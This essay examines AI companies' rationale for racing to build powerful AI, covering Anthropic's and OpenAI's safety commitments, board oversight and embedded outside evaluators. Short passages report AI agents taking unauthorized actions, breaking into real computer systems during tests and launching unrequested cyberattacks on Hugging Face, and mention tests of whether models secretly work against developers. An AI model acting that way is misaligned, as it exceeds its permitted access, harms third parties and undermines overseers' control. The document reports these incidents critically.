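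Google had the technology but kept LaMDA from general release for well over a year. It had a search business and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less to lose. Companies don't always release a product as soon as they can, so a newcomer can change the pace of the race without inventing anything its rivals lack.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the AI boom by several months at most. This is good evidence that one company's refusal changes little when a rival is close behind. However, OpenAI was also founded by people worried about AI, so we can't tell from this episode how much later the boom would have come if neither company had existed.

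Altman has argued that an early start could be safer. In a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, he wrote that many at the company preferred AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If developers wait while chips keep improving, they may be able to use a lot of spare computing power at once, and capabilities could jump too fast for anyone to adapt. An early boom uses up the surplus and gives people time to study weaker systems. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes the boom doesn't lead to more chip production. Nvidia, the main supplier, increased its annual data-centre revenue from $15 billion to $115 billion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and by early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production.

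Nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies. The evidence that OpenAI sped things up is strong, because competitors changed their plans within weeks. For the other companies, the evidence ranges from plausible to thin. None of it shows by how many months they sped things up, or how valuable those months would have been.

### Anthropic's move to the front

Anthropic once held back some of its work, in part to avoid speeding up AI progress. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it said it did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had begun releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

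A month later TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had shown to investors. In it, Anthropic described a plan to build a model ten times as capable as any then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Opus model outperformed its rivals on most of the common tests. By December 2026 the company had the strongest publicly available model.

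In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged a real tension between leading the race to the top and speeding up the field, though he thinks the record vindicates Anthropic's strategy. He said the company had surely handled the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The change of position is defensible. OpenAI and Google were already racing in 2023, and if Gan is right that each further competitor adds less hurry, Anthropic may have concluded that holding back would no longer slow the race much. Holding back also carried a commercial risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious companies, and a company that loses its customers also loses its influence. But the old policy limited *a* directly, by keeping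 Anthropic from setting the pace. Under the new one, Anthropic accepts a larger *a* in exchange for a bigger effect on rivals' safety, which is an improvement only if that effect outweighs the increase in *a*. Amodei's essay gives no estimate of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check his claim that the company has lowered the overall risk.

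## How the reasoning comes to justify itself

In 2023 Anthropic stayed behind the frontier to avoid speeding up AI, and by 2026 it was leading the frontier to make AI safer. Both reasons may have been good, since circumstances had changed. But the argument for control is unusually easy to keep believing whatever happens, partly because people who act on it create some of the evidence for it.

### How fear produces its own evidence

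The loop works like this, with the fourth step leading back to the second:

1. A founder fears that a rival will build the technology carelessly, and starts a laboratory to get there first.
2. The rival sees a new competitor and speeds up.
3. The founder takes the rival's haste as proof that the fear was right.
4. To stay ahead of a rival that is now hurrying, the founder gives up a precaution or buys more computing power, which alarms the rival further.

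OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they did not trust Google with AGI. Google's rush to release AI products in 2023 looked much like what they had feared, but OpenAI had helped cause it, since Google began to hurry only after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The reasoning can come to justify itself without anyone lying. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that AI companies race out of fear, almost always of each other. He adds that people inside the companies have lately begun to fear the AI itself as well. The two fears call for different responses. Winning the race may help if the danger is that the wrong person will control AI, but if nobody will be able to control it, the winner will just be the first to lose control.

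The fourth step is the hardest for the people taking it to notice, because each compromise looks like ordinary business. According to Mowshowitz's list, Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic in October 2026 included its deals for $500 billion of computing power and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that such things were normal business, and they are for a company that has to stay in front. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, the remark would make anything that keeps the company first a safety measure. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled that complaint better.

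Rivals also have to decide whether to judge a company by its statements or its actions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published a paper on June 5, 2026, calling for the leading laboratories to slow down together, and on June 9 released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. The paper and the release are consistent if only a joint slowdown would help, but a competitor planning its next model would probably pay more attention to the release.

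### Why no news counts against it

Suppose new evidence shows that AI is twice as dangerous as everyone thought. In the worked example, the rival's risk rises from 20% to 40% and the newcomer's from 10% to 20%. Control by the more careful newcomer then seems twice as valuable, because it removes 6 percentage points of risk instead of 3.

Suppose instead that AI turns out to be half as dangerous. Control then lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, but the newcomer's own risk has fallen to 5%, and it can argue that the benefits justify a risk that small. The newcomer keeps building in both cases, but it compares itself with its rival when AI looks more dangerous and considers only its own risk when AI looks less dangerous.

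Bad news about the danger strengthens the case for joining only if somebody is certain to build the technology anyway. If the chance is 80%, joining raises the total risk from 16% to 17% with the original figures, before any race effect. If the danger doubles, joining raises the risk from 32% to 34%. Greater danger magnifies the effect of joining, whether good or bad, so it cannot show whether joining was the right decision.

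A leader deciding whether to continue should look for evidence that rivals would slow down if the company did, or that the company's precautions work no better than its rivals' do. Either finding would weaken the argument for continuing, but a company has less reason to look for it than for evidence of danger, which it can use to raise money for safety work or to ask for regulation.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today", although everything was happening faster and the trade-offs had become more acute. The greater danger led him to conclude that the field should slow down, but he still believed Anthropic should be at the front.

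### Hirschman and Arendt on staying inside

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why people may become less willing to leave an institution as it gets worse. A customer whose grocer starts selling bad fruit can avoid it by shopping elsewhere, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. If he also thinks his departure would make the policy worse, he has a reason to stay that grows with the harm, which Hirschman put as "the worse it gets the less can I afford to leave".

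He thought this was usually an excuse for opportunism. But he reluctantly made an exception for governments that could do the most harm, because a few sensible people still inside might be vital in a crisis. He expected there to be more such people than were needed.

Hirschman had in mind the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War and did not resign in public protest. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House official, who had described an "effectiveness trap" in which people kept quiet about one decision to protect their influence over a more important one later. Some doubters spoke up, and their colleagues made them into official dissenters. The dissenter stated his objections at each meeting and felt he had done his duty, while the others felt they had heard both sides. Since everyone knew what he would say and that he would not resign over it, they could safely ignore him.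 Hirschman argued that a complaint gets much of its force from the possibility that the person making it will leave.

Superintelligence is an extreme case of a harm that nobody can escape by resigning. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone would be in as much danger after quitting as before, so this reason for staying is as strong as it can be. But it would be just as strong for someone who had no influence and only thought they did.

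In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt criticised Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and said afterwards that they had stayed to prevent something worse. They accused people who had withdrawn from public life of caring only about their own souls. Arendt replied that those who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". Officials had accepted one measure against the Jews after another, each time on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse could have happened. She conceded that the defence might have made sense if those who stayed had at least tried to overthrow Hitler early on.

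Arendt's point about comparisons applies to AI companies, although her moral verdict does not, since an AI company is not a murderous dictatorship and its work may do enormous good. In the worked example, the newcomer starts with a risk of 10%. It could relax one precaution after another until its risk reached 19%, and at every step it could truthfully say that it was safer than a rival at 20%. By then its control would remove only 0.3 points of risk instead of 3. To notice this, the company would have to compare itself with what it was at the start, and its rival's behaviour gives it no reason to do so.

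### Heisenberg's account of the German bomb

Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime nuclear project, claimed in *Nature* in August 1947 that German physicists had "consciously striven to keep control of the project" from the beginning and had used their influence as experts to direct it.

The article then gives a rather different explanation. Heisenberg wrote that the physicists were "spared the decision" whether to aim at a bomb because the circumstances of 1942 turned their work towards reactors for producing power. On that account, they can take little credit for deciding against a bomb. The journalist Robert Jungk gave the public a bolder version in his 1956 book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which suggested that German physicists had followed their consciences and kept the bomb from Hitler. Jungk later regretted helping to spread what he had come to regard as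 a myth.

Better evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. That evening he explained why he had thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, which was far too much. He worked out a much better figure within about a week. This suggests that he had never studied bomb design very closely, rather than that he knew how to build a bomb and was hiding it.

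Heisenberg's friend Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said the same evening that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, answered that he did not believe that but was thankful they had failed. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to tell the government to put 120,000 people to work on a bomb, and that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad they were building an engine and not a bomb. Max von Laue, another of the ten, had taken no part in the project. He wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had developed their version of events in conversations at the table, which Weizsäcker mostly led, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

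Heisenberg had also visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. In a letter that Jungk printed, he recalled hinting to Bohr that physicists might still be able to prevent atomic bombs. Bohr read this and drafted several replies but never sent them. In the drafts, which his family released in 2002, he remembered Heisenberg giving him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership, and he recalled no hint of an effort to prevent them. Bohr was writing some sixteen years later, and Heisenberg could hardly have spoken plainly in an occupied city, so the two may have misunderstood each other.

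Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg quietly killed the project. One of his best pieces of evidence is a message that reached American officials in April 1941. A physicist who had just left Berlin reported that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what success would bring. The message was second-hand, but unlike the post-war accounts, it dates from before anyone knew how the war would end. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had simply got the physics wrong. Mark Walker gives more weight to the army's judgement that a bomb would come too late for the war. Heisenberg's conduct in 1942 offers evidence both for and against sabotage. In February he told senior officials that a reactor could produce a powerful new explosive, which a saboteur would have had good reason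 to keep to himself. In June he asked the armaments minister, Albert Speer, for so little money that Speer lost interest.

The fairest reading of Heisenberg is probably that he was glad his project failed but did not make it fail. But he could have used his claim to have kept control to justify almost any outcome. If Germany had built a bomb, he could have said that it was better for him to run the project than for a fanatical Nazi to run it. Nobody can check his later account against a wartime statement of what he would refuse to do, because he left none.

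### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project and assist it instead. The trigger was fairly concrete, a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was much vaguer about which projects would qualify, describing them as "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". It would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

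People who start a company because they trust nobody else to build AGI are unlikely to find a rival they trust to do it. The obvious candidate was Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. The two companies came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when the directors who had just removed Altman asked Amodei about a merger. He declined, and Altman was back within days. The directors had asked because of the crisis in their own company, not because they had concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

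Altman left the promise out of his April 2026 principles, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could mean stopping for a while, but he did not say what would trigger a stop or who would decide when that point had been reached. In the same document, he committed OpenAI to transparency about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not mention that he had left the promise out.

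### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's exit condition was stronger than OpenAI's because it did not depend on finding a worthy rival. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. If the abilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

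Anthropic's 2023 policy still allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards catastrophe. In 2024 a footnote widened the exception to cover any other developer that was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its share of the added risk would be small.

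In February 2026 the exception became the main rule. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to provide some safeguards that stronger models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

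An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes the same case, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had met the stricter safeguards it introduced in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, so it gave up the promise to pause before keeping it became very expensive.

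The policy still includes promises to delay. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
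| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| Competitors are close behind and some are careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The argument for control is about the situation in the bottom row, which is also the most likely one because leads are now so short. Anthropic has promised to delay when it would lose the least by stopping, but has not committed itself either way for when it would lose the most.

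This is consistent. If a careless rival really is certain to build the technology, stopping may do little good, and promising to stop regardless could be a mistake. But the old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models whatever anyone else did, so it could act as a check on the argument for control. The new policy can't, because it assumes the argument is correct.

Anthropic also decides what its conditions mean. In July it specified that AI would not count as having dramatically sped up research if overall progress were only steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The reasoning is reasonable, because steady progress is not runaway progress, but the change narrowed the circumstances in which the promises apply. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision about risk. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other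 companies' models, the board and a separate trust must also approve it, which makes it harder to rely on that argument casually.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records an argument over whether Anthropic had given its word at all. One side conceded that people could easily have thought the company had made a commitment it could not later undo, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times, and had pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to, rather than any vague promise about not pushing AI forward. If he is right, the policy helped reassure people who might otherwise have objected sooner.

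### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI working on the early stages of training. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the companies' safety work was not enough to withstand the pressure on it, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and he left the industry.

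The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another employee also agreed with Coxon publicly, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

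Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger and the state of the research, but they drew opposite conclusions about where to work. Hubinger may well be right to stay, because someone has to do alignment research and the most capable models are inside the companies. His statement still matters for estimating *m*, the newcomer's own risk. If no company has a plan for superintelligence, the careful company's risk may be much closer to the careless one's than people assume, which would reduce the value of being the careful one.

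He also said this in public while keeping his job, which Hirschman's officials rarely did. The company deserves some credit for tolerating such candour. But it could also be creating its own official dissenters, if everyone comes to expect the head of alignment science to say there is no plan and nobody changes course when he does.

Leaving gave Coxon a far larger audience than a researcher normally has. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei first called for a slowdown within days, though he may have been planning it already. Umoh notes that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principle from a wish for absolution. Coxon left after three years, which is not very long by that standard, and before Anthropic's shares began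 trading that November.

### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic's best answer to the charge of rationalising is that it has repeatedly given up advantages for the sake of caution. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine examples that Amodei listed in October. In the most substantial, Anthropic had its Mythos models from February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that biologists joked about how strict its safeguards against biological weapons were, and that rivals used those safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions on the list set Anthropic back, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to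 take them.

Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

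The latest case came on 30 November, eleven days after Amodei marked Anthropic's stock market debut at the Nasdaq. He announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from model-building to safety work, in addition to dozens already moved. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, no particular incident had prompted the delay.

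Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and it is too early to know how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. But the decision somewhat weakens the case for abandoning the promise to pause. In February Anthropic had said that it could not commit to pausing alone, yet in November it delayed a model's training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is less clear what Anthropic would do if a delay lasted a year and made it lose the lead. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying this by itself for 14 days, less than a quarter of the time he proposed.

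His broadest promise, made in parentheses in the November essay, is that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. The company can therefore continue as long as it believes safe AI is possible, even if nobody has achieved it. Hubinger can say that the company has no plan for superintelligence, and Amodei can still believe that somebody will find one. Hardly any incident or failed test could show that safe AI is impossible, so the company could continue through almost any amount of bad news without breaking this promise.

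### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A rationalisation can have a true conclusion. Anthropic may be right to lead whatever its motives, and Heisenberg may have been relieved to be building a reactor whatever he said about it later. It is more useful to ask whether the reasoning could ever have led the leader to stop. Outsiders can check whether the leader said beforehand what would change their mind, whether anyone else could judge that it had happened, and whether the leader has ever acted on such a condition when it meant giving up something valuable.

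| Claim or decision | Stated beforehand | Who judges | Acted on at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg kept control of the German project | No | Heisenberg | Not that anyone has shown |
| OpenAI would assist a safer rival | Yes, in 2018 | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic would pause if safeguards fell behind | Yes, in 2023 | Anthropic | It added safeguards, then withdrew the promise |
| Anthropic held back Mythos | No specific promise required it | Anthropic | Yes, part of its lead |
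| Anthropic would stop if safe AI seemed impossible | Yes, but vaguely | Anthropic | No |

Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no bomb, did better than most of these, although he had told no one else his condition. The companies' greatest weakness is that each one judges whether it has met the conditions it set for itself. Anthropic now lets outside evaluators work inside the company, but they cannot order it to stop.

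Anthropic's current delay will soon provide another test. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic publishes its standard for satisfactory progress before then, others will be able to tell whether it ended the delay because it met that standard or because it no longer wanted to wait.

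## Giving others power over the person in charge

In June 2023 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that nobody should trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and within five days he had his job back.

A leader who only promises to stop still decides when to do so, but some leaders have let other people decide. This is some evidence of good faith, because a person who wants control purely for safety should want someone to stop them if they become careless. It can also lower the risk. Suppose the newcomer in the worked example would otherwise let its own risk rise from 10% to 19%, so that its control reduced the overall risk by only 0.3 percentage points. A board with a 50% chance of restoring the original standard would lower the newcomer's average risk to 14.5%, and its control would then reduce the overall risk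 by 1.65 points. Even an unreliable check is therefore worth having, provided it has some chance of working when the leader resists.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

In 2014, DeepMind's founders wanted Google to set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that an unpublished agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and that all three founders sat on it. On paper, this small group could overrule Google about AGI. But the power would take effect only once AGI existed, and since neither company published the terms, nobody outside could tell whether Google was keeping to them.

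In 2015 Musk hosted a meeting of the council at SpaceX, and the guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. Musk's chief of staff later told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the council was "basically bullshit". A few months later Musk helped launch OpenAI, which probably made Google less willing to show outsiders DeepMind's plans again.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had considered one that nonprofits use, among other ideas, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and left ethical review of DeepMind's work to a council made up mostly of Google executives.

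Google had little reason to agree, since it owned and funded DeepMind. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the computers, the code and probably most of the researchers. The founders had said that the terms of the sale ruled out military uses of their work, but in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

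DeepMind had a more modest arrangement that did work for a while. From 2016 a panel of unpaid outsiders, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, reviewed its projects with British hospitals. They could question staff, hire experts and publish what they found, and they produced two annual reports. In the second, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its independence from Google's parent company. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would take over the hospital work, and it wound up the panel. Moving the work ended the review without anyone having to overrule or censor the reviewers.

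### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors had much stronger powers, and could dismiss the chief executive for any reason. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but the directors did not show it to the staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

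By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Some employees admired Altman, and many were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done. They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. On Tuesday night the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

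The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its rights but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board the same day. That May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account makes safety more relevant, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it, even if no particular product worries it.

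The directors handled the dismissal badly, and they might have won if they had explained themselves and spoken to senior staff first. Boards and investors sometimes remove powerful founders. Travis Kalanick resigned as head of Uber in 2017 after several of its largest investors demanded it. But those investors acted partly to protect the value of their shares. A board that acts for safety may be asking staff and investors to give up a lot of money, so it should expect most of them to oppose it.

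The directors' main power over Altman was also too drastic. Firing him put the whole company at risk, which made it easy for nearly everyone there to unite behind him. A power to delay one model or demand particular documents would have threatened far fewer people.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's new structure

A year later, OpenAI faced a check it had not designed. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. American states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say. In May 2025, after talks with them and protests from campaigners, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

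The reorganisation took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. However, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the terms agreed with the states, directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release.

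This committee can hold back a model without dismissing anyone, a smaller power that the old board lacked. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. However, when the new structure began, almost everyone else on the foundation's board, including Altman, was also a director of the company. For the foundation to overrule the company, most of these people would have to reverse their own decisions. Kolter told the Associated Press that confidentiality prevented him from saying whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has worked.

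The attorneys general got further with OpenAI than its own directors had, without going to court. Their authority came from state law, so Altman could not withdraw it and a staff walkout would not have weakened it. But that authority only let them insist that a charity keep to its purpose, and they had no expertise in judging whether a particular model was safe.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

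In September 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people who own no shares in the company for their own benefit. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority. Anthropic picked the first five trustees, and trustees choose their successors. They are supposed to appoint directors who will balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

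The trustees can therefore overrule Amodei only through the directors, a majority of whom could replace him. The trustees cannot halt a model themselves, and Anthropic's safety policy gives them a more direct say only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks.

Under Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This has a sensible purpose, because trustees can make mistakes too, and nobody elects them. But it means that the trust's power depends partly on the investors it is supposed to restrain choosing not to change it.

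The trust was also slow to use its power to appoint directors. It appointed its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in 2026. Two of the five original trustees had left by April 2024, both to avoid conflicts with their other work. One of them, Paul Christiano, among the most respected researchers on AI alignment, went to the American government's new AI safety institute. Few people understand the technology, have no stake in it and can spare the time to be trustees.

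No public dispute has yet tested the trust's power over Amodei. If its directors ever dismissed him over safety, they would face a problem like the OpenAI board's, because the staff own valuable shares and largely admire him. The company's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so their price would also react within minutes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest measure is to place outside evaluators inside a company, where they look at what it is doing and publish what they find. They have no power to overrule anyone. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

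Evaluators used to test a model mainly when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Earlier that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. This happened well before there was a final version, so testing the final version could not have caught it. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

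Anthropic's arrangement goes furthest. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got desks, company equipment and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

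An assessment that METR began in August shows some of the value of such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but "about two" would have told readers more, and they would not have known this without outside evaluators.

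METR could report this discrepancy, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence out of the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and where its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

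OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which OpenAI named four evaluators. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ in other ways:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
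| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people to OpenAI for four months and could publicly explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. He thought OpenAI had chosen four good evaluators and deserved credit for acting when nobody was forcing it to, but that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on that last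 point in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may come in and decides on each request for more access.

Apollo has already used its right to complain. By 4 December it was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Because of the complaint, outsiders can read Apollo's eventual report with these limits in mind, but the complaint doesn't get Apollo the missing access.

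The most important of Transluce's terms may be that its full, unredacted report goes to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Most evaluators can find problems but have no power to stop anything. The committee can stop a release, but it relies heavily on what the company tells it. If the committee is willing to act, the report makes it less dependent on the company's account and gives Transluce some influence over whether a release goes ahead.

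### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, thinks arrangements like these are bound to fail. He believes Amodei is sincere but still objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that supervisors sit inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he argues, companies capture the supervisors who are meant to watch them.

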